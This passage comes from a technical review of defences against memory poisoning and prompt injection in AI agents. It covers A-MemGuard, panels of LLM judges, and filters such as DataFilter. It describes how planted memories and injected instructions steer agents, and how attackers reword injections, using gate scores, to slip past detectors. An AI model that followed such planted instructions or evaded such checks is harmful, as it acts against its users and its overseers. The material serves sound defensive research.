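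Lessons are meant to stop an agent's errors from reinforcing themselves. An agent that acts on a planted memory may save the result as a successful precedent, which makes the same decision more likely next time. Wei and colleagues found that attempts to plant memories in agents without a defence succeeded more often with each round of interaction.

### Results from the developers

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on two agents, one that handled health records and one that answered questions from StrategyQA. They used two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, each with two retrievers, DPR and REALM. The table shows percentages without and with A-MemGuard. Accuracy was measured on ordinary questions.

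| Model and retriever | Health records: attack success | Health records: accuracy | StrategyQA: attack success | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 | 36.0 → 23.3 | 63.0 → 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPR | 100 → 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 | 48.1 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 | 28.2 → 18.0 | 71.1 → 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REALM | 100 → 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 | 53.8 → 34.4 | 59.5 → 54.2 |

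Wei and colleagues state in their ICML summary that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits only an early stage of the attack on health records, when a planted memory reaches the agent. The success rate at that stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Attacks that ran to the end fell by 64 to 94% on health records and by 11 to 36% on StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so some of the remaining cases counted as successes may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's aim.

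The other defences did much worse on health records. An LLM auditor, with much the same instructions as the one in Liu and colleagues' tests, left attack success at 100% in three of the four set-ups and at 72% in the fourth. A small trained classifier and a filter for improbable wording both left it above 90%. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy of the four defences in every set-up, but on health records its lead was about one point or less in three of the four set-ups. Most of the health-record percentages match fractions of 47, which suggests the test had only about 47 questions. A one-point lead would then amount to less than one question, and the true rate behind the 36.2% could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

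On multiple-choice questions, A-MemGuard lowered the average success rate of the MINJA attack from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% with Llama. The auditor lowered it to 56.7% and 60.0%, respectively. The averages cover nine subject words that the attack targeted, and results varied widely among them. For "patient", attack success with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 80% to 70%.

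A-MemGuard roughly doubled the cost on health records, to about 7,800 tokens from 3,600 without a defence. The auditor used about 8,000.

To explain why comparison works, Wei and colleagues extracted the links between things mentioned in harmless and malicious records from 17 kinds of agent task. Fewer than 1% of the links appeared in both types of record. Two sets of harmless records might also share few exact links, which limits how much this result explains.

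### A repeat on newer models

Liu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested A-MemGuard in 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows attack success without and with A-MemGuard in the same twelve cases they used to test the auditor.

| Attack and task | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% → 65.2% | 62.5% → 11.8% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% → 12.1% | 37.5% → 3.6% |
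| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% → 7.0% | 80.0% → 62.0% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% → 14.4% | 62.5% → 3.2% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% → 68.6% | 45.6% → 0% |

Attack success fell in all twelve cases, and to below 5% in five of them. A-MemGuard did better than the auditor in ten of the twelve. Comparing memories therefore seems to help on newer models too, though not reliably. With the second retriever, attack success in Claude's AgentPoison test on StrategyQA was 1.5% instead of 62.0%.

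Planted memories also reached the agent much more often than in Wei and colleagues' original health-record tests. On the eICU records, one still reached it in 75% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 86% with Claude, compared with about 2% in the original tests. The models and records differ, but the number of planted memories may matter too. Liu and colleagues planted four by default, and if a question brings up several at once, they can form the majority.

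The effect on ordinary questions was mixed. With the first retriever, accuracy rose in five of the six AgentPoison cases, perhaps because the undefended agents were doing badly. It fell in four of the six MINJA cases, by up to 11 points. With the second retriever, accuracy on the two sets of medical records fell by 3 to 30 points. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy came from dropping good memories.

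Here A-MemGuard needed about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens for ten questions, whereas the auditor needed 214 seconds and 64,000 tokens. In a test with several cooperating agents, the agents completed 89.9% of tasks under A-MemGuard and 90.0% under the auditor. Wei and colleagues had found A-MemGuard ahead in a similar test, 95.0% to 86.7%.

### False alarms among honest memories

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the comparison rejects genuine records. It is a benchmark for agents that condense several past experiences into a rule of at most 120 words and answer later questions from that rule. It tests five ways the rule can go wrong. In three of them every experience is true, but the agent learns from experiences in too narrow a setting, keeps an unrepresentative selection of them, or takes them in an order that gives the last ones too much weight.

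These agents don't retrieve separate memories, so Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard. Their version uses a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge to compare the experiences behind the rule. It quarantines any experience that the judge labels anomalous or gives a divergence score above 0.5, and it also supplies lessons to the agent when it answers. The results may therefore understate how well the original system would perform with a stronger judge.

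The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with this version on multiple-choice questions. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly both without a memory and with a clean one. The last two columns show the share of records that the judge quarantined in the tests with DeepSeek.

| What was changed | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Quarantined, clean history | Quarantined, altered history |
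|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored rule itself | 31.7% → 31.7% | 20.4% → 20.4% | not checked | not checked |
| Some records fabricated | 66.2% → 63.9% | 19.1% → 30.7% | 26.8% | 16.2% |
| True records, narrow setting | 70.4% → 66.1% | 46.9% → 46.3% | 46.5% | 17.9% |
| True records, biased selection | 68.9% → 69.9% | 52.4% → 55.4% | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| True records, harmful order | 56.8% → 21.4% | 37.1% → 14.2% | 34.1% | 28.7% |

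All the records in the clean histories were genuine, so every quarantine there was a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate was between 27% and 46%. The judge quarantined more from the clean histories than from the altered ones in every condition it could check. Pan and colleagues suggest that valid but varied experiences can lead to diverging paths, while altered histories may be internally consistent. In the narrow-setting condition, for example, the clean history included cases where a different action was right. An agent that knows the exceptions to a rule will have a more varied memory than one that overapplies the rule.

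A judge that assessed each record separately rejected at most 4.1% of the clean records, but only 1.3% of the records in histories with fabricated entries.

The large improvement in the last row probably has little to do with detecting corruption, since both histories contained the same true records in a different order. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the records at random, DeepSeek answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.1% for the harmful order. Anything that disturbed the harmful order could have helped, including removing a third of the records.

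High false-alarm rates also occur outside the adapted version. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 44.9% and a recall of 75.6% for A-MemGuard across nine test cases. At false-alarm rates between 27% and 46%, an agent that retrieves four clean memories per question will lose between one and two of them on average.

Answers suffered less than these rates might suggest. With clean memories, the adapted A-MemGuard made DeepSeek wrong on 2.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Claude on 5.2%. But the benchmark used questions selected because the models could answer them without any memory, so losing a record did little harm. Losing a record would matter more for a question the model can't answer without it, such as one about a customer's contract.

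### When most of the retrieved memories are corrupted

Wei and colleagues assume that most records in an agent's memory are sound and only a small fraction are malicious, reasoning that attackers have to limit what they plant to avoid detection. This is plausible for the store as a whole. However, A-MemGuard compares only the few memories retrieved for one question, so most of those must be sound for the comparison to work.

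If 1% of a store were corrupted and the agent drew four memories at random, it would draw three or more corrupted ones only about four times in a million. But an attacker can write planted memories, like planted passages, to match a particular question, so four planted memories in a store of 10,000 could be all four that the agent retrieves for that question.

In the email example, suppose three of the four memories are planted and all recommend answering urgent emails first. Each planted memory's reasoning path conflicts with one of the other three, so the memory scores 1/3. The sound memory's path conflicts with all three others, so it scores 1. A-MemGuard drops the sound memory, keeps the planted ones, and stores the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. If two memories are planted and two are sound, every memory scores 2/3, so a threshold of 0.5 removes them all.

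The fabricated records in *MemForm* came close to testing this case. A typical altered history had four records, three of them fabricated, so the genuine record was the likely outlier. The comparison barely changed attack success with DeepSeek and raised it from 19.1% to 30.7% with Claude. Such a history arguably falls outside Wei and colleagues' assumptions, but the result shows that when those assumptions fail, the check can be worse than having none, as it was with Claude.

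Retrieving more memories helps as long as the additional ones are clean. If an attacker has planted *a* entries and all of them rank at the top, the agent must retrieve at least 2*a* + 1 memories for the sound ones to be in the majority. Wei and colleagues varied the number in their health-record test with Llama:

| Memories retrieved | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1% | 46.8% |
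| 4 | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 27.7% | 64.8% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 66.0% |

An attacker can cancel this gain by planting more memories. Liu and colleagues increased the number of planted memories from 4 to 64 and found that more attacks got past A-MemGuard at the higher numbers. The defender also has to generate another line of reasoning for each additional memory, while planting another entry may take the attacker very little effort.

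The judge can go against the majority. Wei and colleagues describe the consensus as the most frequent or most logically coherent line of reasoning, so a capable model might choose one true memory over three absurd ones. That relies on the judge's general knowledge, which doesn't help with private facts. The same model also reasons from every memory, so its blind spots can affect every line of reasoning, whereas a panel of different judges could outvote one judge's errors.

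An agent's own mistake can produce a corrupted majority, even without an attacker. An agent that wrongly concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan may save the claim in a call summary, a draft quote and a list of open tasks. When it later retrieves all three, they agree because they share a source. Counting them as one piece of evidence would correct for this, but only if the system records where each note came from.

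### A single memory, or a correct exception

The divergence score is undefined when there is only one memory, because there are no other paths to compare. This happened in every *MemForm* case in which the stored rule itself had been changed, so the adapted A-MemGuard skipped the check and attack success did not change. The same would apply to an assistant's only note on a subject, a likely situation when one document plants one false memory, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

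Having two memories to compare is hardly better than having one. If they disagree, each differs equally from the other, so the judge can choose between them only by their content. Planted memories reached the agent in 19.1% of cases when Wei and colleagues retrieved two memories, and in none when they retrieved four. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for questions with few memories, such as having a judge check each memory on its own or asking the user.

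A memory can also be the outlier because it is the only correct one. For example, three old notes might record that a client wants invoices by post, while a fourth, newer note records that the client has switched to email. The new note scores 1 and the old ones score 1/3. Every genuine change looks like this at first. The dates would show which note is current, but the judge sees them only if the model happened to include them in the paths.

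In an example from Wei and colleagues, an agent was asked what is essential to "societal security", and the right answer was identity. The judge dropped the planted memory, but it also dropped a harmless one about sovereignty because it did not answer the question directly. The agent still answered correctly because the two remaining memories both pointed to identity. On the general risk of losing harmless memories, Wei and colleagues respond that A-MemGuard kept accuracy higher than the other defences did. However, their benchmarks use stores of past examples, many of which can stand in for one another, while a fact such as a client's change of billing address may exist in only one note and would be lost to the agent if the judge dropped it.

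A false alarm can also affect later questions, because the path of the dropped memory becomes a lesson. In the invoice example, the agent would later receive a warning against sending invoices by email. Wei and colleagues didn't isolate this effect, but they found that accuracy depended on how many lessons the agent retrieved. On health records, accuracy was 34.0% with two lessons, 63.8% with four and 46.8% with eight. They attribute the decline beyond four to distracting noise.

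Liu and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of a suspicious memory instead of dropping it at once. An unusual but sound memory can regain its weight if the agent keeps retrieving it for tasks that succeed. The method therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether a task succeeded. A coding agent can get this from its tests within minutes, but if an assistant sends an invoice to the wrong address, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

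## Measurements of panels of judges

The case for panels is that models from different makers should make different mistakes, many of which a majority vote would cancel. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed grading AI answers this way in *Replacing Judges with Juries* and called the method a Panel of LLM Evaluators. They also wanted to reduce bias, because a language model tends to rate its own answers too highly and judges from other makers can outvote it. Later studies of panels usually start from their paper.

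Their panel had three small models of the time: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge decided separately whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the panel's verdict was the most common one. The table shows agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

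| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member alone | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three sets of questions. It beat its best member by at most 0.014, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than that member. The GPT-4 result also depended on the prompt, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. Using the panel did remove the need to choose a single judge, and the best member was Haiku on two of the sets and Command R on the third.

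### Nine judges, about two effective votes

In May 2026, Kohli measured how much the mistakes of nine judges differ. The judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They were tested on text inference, with 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

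| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and was less accurate than it on the other two datasets. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because an operator needs labelled examples to identify the best one. But the last row shows how much accuracy the panel lost to shared errors, regardless of which judge the operator would have picked.

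To produce that row, Kohli first counted how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed. A program then used those rates to draw nine random votes per item, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones and, like them, do worse on items that divide people, but one judge's mistake no longer makes another's more likely. The real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one on MNLI, 14 lower on SNLI and 7.6 lower on AlphaNLI.

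An item can also be easy for people and hard for language models. The simulation treats this as correlated error, which is reasonable for an operator because the judges fail together whatever the cause. Disputed answers are a bigger problem for the comparison. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

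Unanimous verdicts were wrong much more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. The nine judges all gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and it was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about one such item in 5,000. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the judges disagreed.

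Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes, without using the right answers. It closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated judges on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers this method unstable and estimates that a stable one can close at most 11% of the gap.

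At least one judge gave the right answer on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items. But methods that learn how far to trust each judge in general can't identify the items on which the two or three dissenters are right.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges' errors to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Adding judges didn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three tasks and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by this measure.

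### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) reported a panel with similar correlations that did better than each of its members. The team, at Amazon, wanted to check machine-made labels for 12,726 products. A judge reads a product's description and decides whether a stated property, such as the colour silver, is correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same family and 0.34 between families.

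| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% (best: 92.1%) |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

Scarinci and colleagues set the reference labels in a way that favours the panel. When the panel's majority agreed with the machine-made label, as it did for 88.9% of products, they accepted the label as correct without human review. An expert decided the rest. The expert later audited 400 of the agreed cases and found 12 wrong, from which the team estimates an error rate of 2.4% among all agreed cases. The panel's mistakes on these cases, an estimated 2.1% of all products, were therefore scored as correct.

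Subtracting these lowers the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. The best single judge's accuracy might rise or fall, because that judge was marked wrong wherever it was right and the panel was wrong. To match the panel's true accuracy, it must have been right on about three quarters of those products. That seems unlikely for judges whose errors are correlated, so the panel is probably still more accurate, though perhaps by less than three percentage points.

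The best judge on each panel was about four points more accurate than the average judge, both in SynthAVE and on MNLI. But voting removed 60% of the average judge's errors in SynthAVE and only 14% on MNLI.

Part of the explanation is that the product judges made fewer errors individually. In the simple model used earlier for three judges, the judges all cast the same vote on a share of items equal to their correlation and vote independently on the rest. Each product judge errs 12% of the time, and 21 such judges voting independently almost never produce a wrong majority. Nearly all of the panel's errors would therefore come from the 36% of items on which the judges cast the same vote, for an error rate of about 0.36 × 12% = 4.3%. Each MNLI judge errs 32% of the time, and nine of them voting independently produce a wrong majority 13% of the time, so their panel would err on about 21% of items.

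The real error rates were 4.8% and 28%. The model fits the product panel well, but the MNLI panel did worse than its average correlation predicts. Its judges often leaned the same way, and a majority vote reinforces a shared leaning. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where people saw none.

### Choosing the members

SynthAVE suggests varying the models before varying the prompts, since three models with one prompt beat one model with three prompts. Kohli's results show that models from different companies can still make correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to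 1.93. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

An operator therefore has to measure how much the judges' errors overlap on labelled examples. Li and colleagues did this for panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

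*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, tested combinations of models on a task closer to a gate's. The test set had 770 harmless prompts from public chatbots and 159 attacks. The paper reports F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-5.1 alone scored 0.880, adding GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it to 0.901. Only four of ten pairs beat their better member, two of ten trios beat the best pair within them, and none of the five groups of four beat its best trio. Both models in the best pair came from the same maker. With so few attacks, the smallest gains could come from one or two verdicts.

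How the judges' outputs are combined matters more when they give scores instead of verdicts. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) show in *RoPoLL* that a single consistently biased judge can pull an average arbitrarily far off, however many judges there are. They replace the ordinary average with one that limits the influence of extreme scores.

### Disagreement as a signal

Unlike a single judge, a panel also shows where judges disagree. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) used a panel this way. Skill files are folders of instructions and scripts that a coding agent loads for a task, and planted text in them can lead the agent to run harmful commands. The panel read the logs of 5,629 test runs, rather than the skill files themselves, and decided whether the agent had run the planted command or declared that it would.

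The three judges were small open models. The table shows the share of runs that each flagged as successful attacks.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| Estimate from human labels | 95.5% | 70.9% |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. By this measure, the judges agreed moderately well on Gemini CLI but no better than chance on Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen Code's logs were often ambiguous, with the agent mentioning the command and then moving on to other work. Llama judged almost every attack on Qwen Code successful, while Mistral judged fewer than a quarter successful.

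One of the researchers labelled 220 of the runs that had split the panel, without seeing the votes. The majority was right on 93.6% of them, which is surprisingly good for judges who agreed only by chance. This is probably because Llama flagged nearly every run and Mistral passed most of them, which left Gemma with the deciding vote on most Qwen runs. With a majority vote, the researchers still didn't need to know beforehand that Gemma was the judge to trust.

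The three judges disagreed on at least 72% of the Qwen runs, so sending split verdicts to a person would have meant a lot of reading. Mistral flagged only 22.4% of these runs and Llama passed only 5.2%, so the judges can have been unanimous on at most 27.6%. For Gemini CLI, they disagreed on at least 9% of runs. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, instead of a person to break ties on the split Qwen runs gave worse results than a simple majority vote. It agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.85 for the majority, because it tended to judge how the run ended instead of what the agent had declared.

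Disagreement between judges can't reveal errors they all share. The same researcher checked 20 unanimous runs and found one wrong. In SynthAVE, the expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Reviewers who read the split cases should also read a random sample of the unanimous ones.

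One safeguard from the skill-file panel would suit a gate. Each judge had to quote the line that justified its flag, and a program discarded the flag if the quotation didn't appear in the log. In early runs, one judge had invented the quotations for most of its flags.

### What nobody has measured

Kohli's study concerns text inference, and SynthAVE concerns product labels. No one appears to have published a measurement of how strongly judges' errors correlate on retrieved documents or agent memories.

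The closest measurement is *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), which changed numbers or names in short factual statements, 300 of each kind, and asked three small judges to accept or reject each statement without looking anything up. The judges' misses correlated at 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three judges accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their misses were independent, by a factor of 3 for altered numbers and 18 for altered names. The factor is larger for names despite the slightly lower correlation, probably because the judges missed fewer altered names. Independent judges who each miss few statements almost never all miss the same one, so even a few shared misses produce a large factor.

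When the same judges received a trusted reference with each statement, they never unanimously accepted a false statement. This suggests that adding a reference helps more than adding another judge. Zhou and Lin's system therefore looks up references for every statement that a risky panel accepts. In a memory store where nearly every note is clean, that would mean looking up references for nearly every note, and there may be no reference for private facts.

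It is also unclear how often different kinds of checks make the same errors. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model kept an AUROC of 0.91 on one group of planted instructions, while two small trained classifiers fell to 0.62 and 0.42. A panel combining both kinds might catch more corruption. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which concerns grading answers, a jury of three large models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors made by a small decision model.

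An experiment to settle this would need perhaps 1,000 corrupted items and at least as many clean ones. The corrupted items should cover false facts, stale facts, contradictions and planted instructions, and the clean ones should include difficult cases, such as harmless commands and recent changes of preference. Every judge would see the same items with the same surrounding information, and each judge's threshold would be set to give the same false-alarm rate. The items should come from many sources instead of a few templates, and they have to be hard enough that every judge misses some, because the correlation between judges' misses can't be measured for a judge that has none.

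Suppose each judge misses 20% of the 1,000 corrupted items. Two independent judges would then both miss about 40 of them, while two judges with an error correlation of 0.4 would both miss about 104. The difference would be easy to see. The researchers should repeat the calculation for the clean items.

The experiment would also need a baseline, and the natural one for judges is two calls to the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used a similar baseline for seven defences against jailbreaks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They ran the same attack twice on an undefended model, and the successes of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of defences was clearly more correlated than that, and the difficulty of the individual requests explained much of the overlap. If the misses of a judge from a different maker overlap with the first judge's as much as a second call's would,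 the panel has gained nothing from using a different maker.

### What a panel costs

Each judge in a panel of three reads everything, so the panel costs the sum of the three judges' prices. If the judges run in parallel, the panel takes as long as its slowest judge. Verga and colleagues' panel was still seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, because its judges were small models. All three together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was no better on their task.

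A panel saves no computation when it replaces a single judge as small as its members. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models at deciding whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, while the model Phi-4 alone scored 89.55% with a third of the computation. Letting the judges debate made them less accurate.

In SynthAVE, running all 21 judge configurations cost $22.83 per 1,000 products, while individual ones cost $0.14 to $4.39. Measured against the team's own labels, the full panel made about 31 fewer errors per 1,000 products than the best single judge, so each avoided error cost roughly 60 to 73 cents. A nine-judge panel from three model families cost $2.08 per 1,000 products, and panels with that composition were on average 1.5 points less accurate than the full panel. Either price may be acceptable for a one-time check of a document collection.

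For a gate that runs while a user waits, delay may matter more than price. In the GovTech tests, GPT-5.1 took 4.0 seconds per prompt, and the best trio would have taken at least 5.9 seconds because it included Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite took 1.5 seconds and scored 0.843, compared with 0.901 for the trio. GovTech chose Flash-Lite alone for its public chatbots.

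## Tests in which the text tries to sway the judge

A panel can outvote one judge's mistake, but every judge has to read the suspect text, and an attacker can write that text to sway them all. A judge's prompt contains both the operator's question and the text to check, with no firm boundary between them. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, points out that planted text can therefore influence a judge before the judge has assessed any facts. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model used as a detector shares the weaknesses of the model it protects.

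A judge may follow an instruction in the text it checks, as the main model might, or it may miss corruption that someone has reworded to look clean. Small trained classifiers don't follow instructions, but rewording can still fool them.

*Confidently Wrong* tested whether text addressed to a judge can sway it by adding such text to about 210 planted instructions. The miss rate of the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. It missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The same additions reduced the miss rates of two classifiers, from 55.7% to 4.3% and from 68.1% to 18.6%, because the added text made the instructions look more like attacks. The judge missed most of the attacks even without the additions because its threshold, which was set on a different kind of prompt, was too high for these texts.

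Judges can also react to instructions meant for the main model. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests, the Llama-3.3-70B judge repeated the planted marker word in 146 of 1,529 replies about attack pages (9.5%), although its prompt marked the page as untrusted and asked only for scores. The judge may sometimes have been quoting the marker as evidence, and its AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the instructions rarely made its verdicts worse. But none of the instructions targeted the judge, so the tests don't show how it would respond to ones that did. The small gate, Kev, writes no text, so it can't repeat a marker, but an attacker can still try to lower the scores it gives.

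### An attacker who could see the gate's scores

Ghadamyari and Habibi tested this on 200 retrieved attack pages. A language model rewrote the instruction on each page up to eight times, and after each attempt it received Kev's score and the main model's answer. Every page ended up scoring below 0.35, the stricter of the two main thresholds. The table shows how many of the 200 attacks succeeded, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

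| | Mitigations alone | Mitigations and Kev |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 29 (14.5%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| Rewritten instructions | 13 (6.5%) | 7 (3.5%) |

Rewriting got every instruction past the gate's main question but cut the number of successful attacks by about half. Ghadamyari and Habibi argue that an AI is less likely to obey an instruction that no longer addresses an AI. The left-hand column supports this, because the number of pages with successful attacks fell from 29 to 13 even without a gate. Kev can't have dropped pages in the bottom row for containing instructions, so the difference between 13 and 7 there probably comes from its filler score or from chance.

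*Confidently Wrong* found a similar trade-off for 91 planted instructions. Rewriting them raised one classifier's miss rate from 59.3% to 98.9% and another's from 64.8% to 86.8%, but the main model followed only 15 to 20% of the rewritten instructions, compared with 38.5% of the originals. However, in the one category where the main model had followed every original, 69% of the rewritten versions got past one of the classifiers and still worked, though this category had only 13 instructions.

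The Kev result is reassuring but limited. With 7 successes in 200, the true rate could be between about 2% and 7%. An attacker who has seen the main model's answers can also use whichever version of each page works. That attacker would succeed on 13 to 20 of the 200 pages with the gate in place, depending on how many pages both versions worked on. The main model was also small, and a more capable model might follow subtler instructions. Ghadamyari and Habibi leave tests of attackers with more attempts, a stronger rewriter or access to Kev's weights for future experiments.

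### DataFilter against fixed and adaptive attacks

DataFilter, a language model with eight billion parameters, removes what look like planted instructions from retrieved text and returns the rest, instead of giving a verdict. It also reads the user's request, which it needs to distinguish planted instructions from those that belong in the text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained it on ordinary texts with simulated attacks added. A version trained without the request stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but did so by deleting all sentences that looked like instructions, including useful ones.

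DataFilter reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and lowered the main model's performance by about 1%. Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks aimed at the filter. These attacks succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases, compared with 16 to 78% without a defence.

An automated attacker that knew about the defence and kept improving its attempts succeeded in 83% of AgentDojo cases with DataFilter, compared with 100% without a defence. It succeeded in 93% of cases with PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose language model to find the planted text. Wang and colleagues call this attacker an unrealistic but useful worst case, and they list such attacks among DataFilter's limitations. Their hand-written attacks were also adaptive, but none succeeded on the same benchmark. An adaptive test can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker is weak.

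*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) tested DataFilter and other checks on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. The adaptive attacker was a small language model (four billion parameters) that saw only the system's responses. The table shows the average success of two fixed attacks and the adaptive one. The last column shows how well the main model did its tasks without an attack.

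| Check | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Task score, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% and 72% | 99% | 74% |
| DataFilter | 37% and 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 50% and 58% | 92% | 74% |
| DataSentinel (trained language model) | 26% and 12% | 45% | 55% |
| PIGuard (small classifier) | 27% and 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard (small classifier) | 30% and 25% | 92% | 66% |

DataFilter did much worse against fixed attacks here than in its developers' tests, and it reduced the main model's performance more. The adaptive attack's success rate against it averaged 58% but varied widely. On the seven sets with short texts or retrieved passages, the attack succeeded in 65 to 98% of cases. On some of the sets with long documents, it succeeded in under 12%, but this may be partly because DataFilter deleted too much. In one of those sets, the main model had to find the right passage in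 a long text, and DataFilter lowered the model's score from 100% to 34% when there was no attack.

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference from the original results. On AgentDojo, Geng and colleagues measured an 8% attack success rate with DataFilter, which is far below 22% but still higher than the 0 to 1.2% its developers reported.

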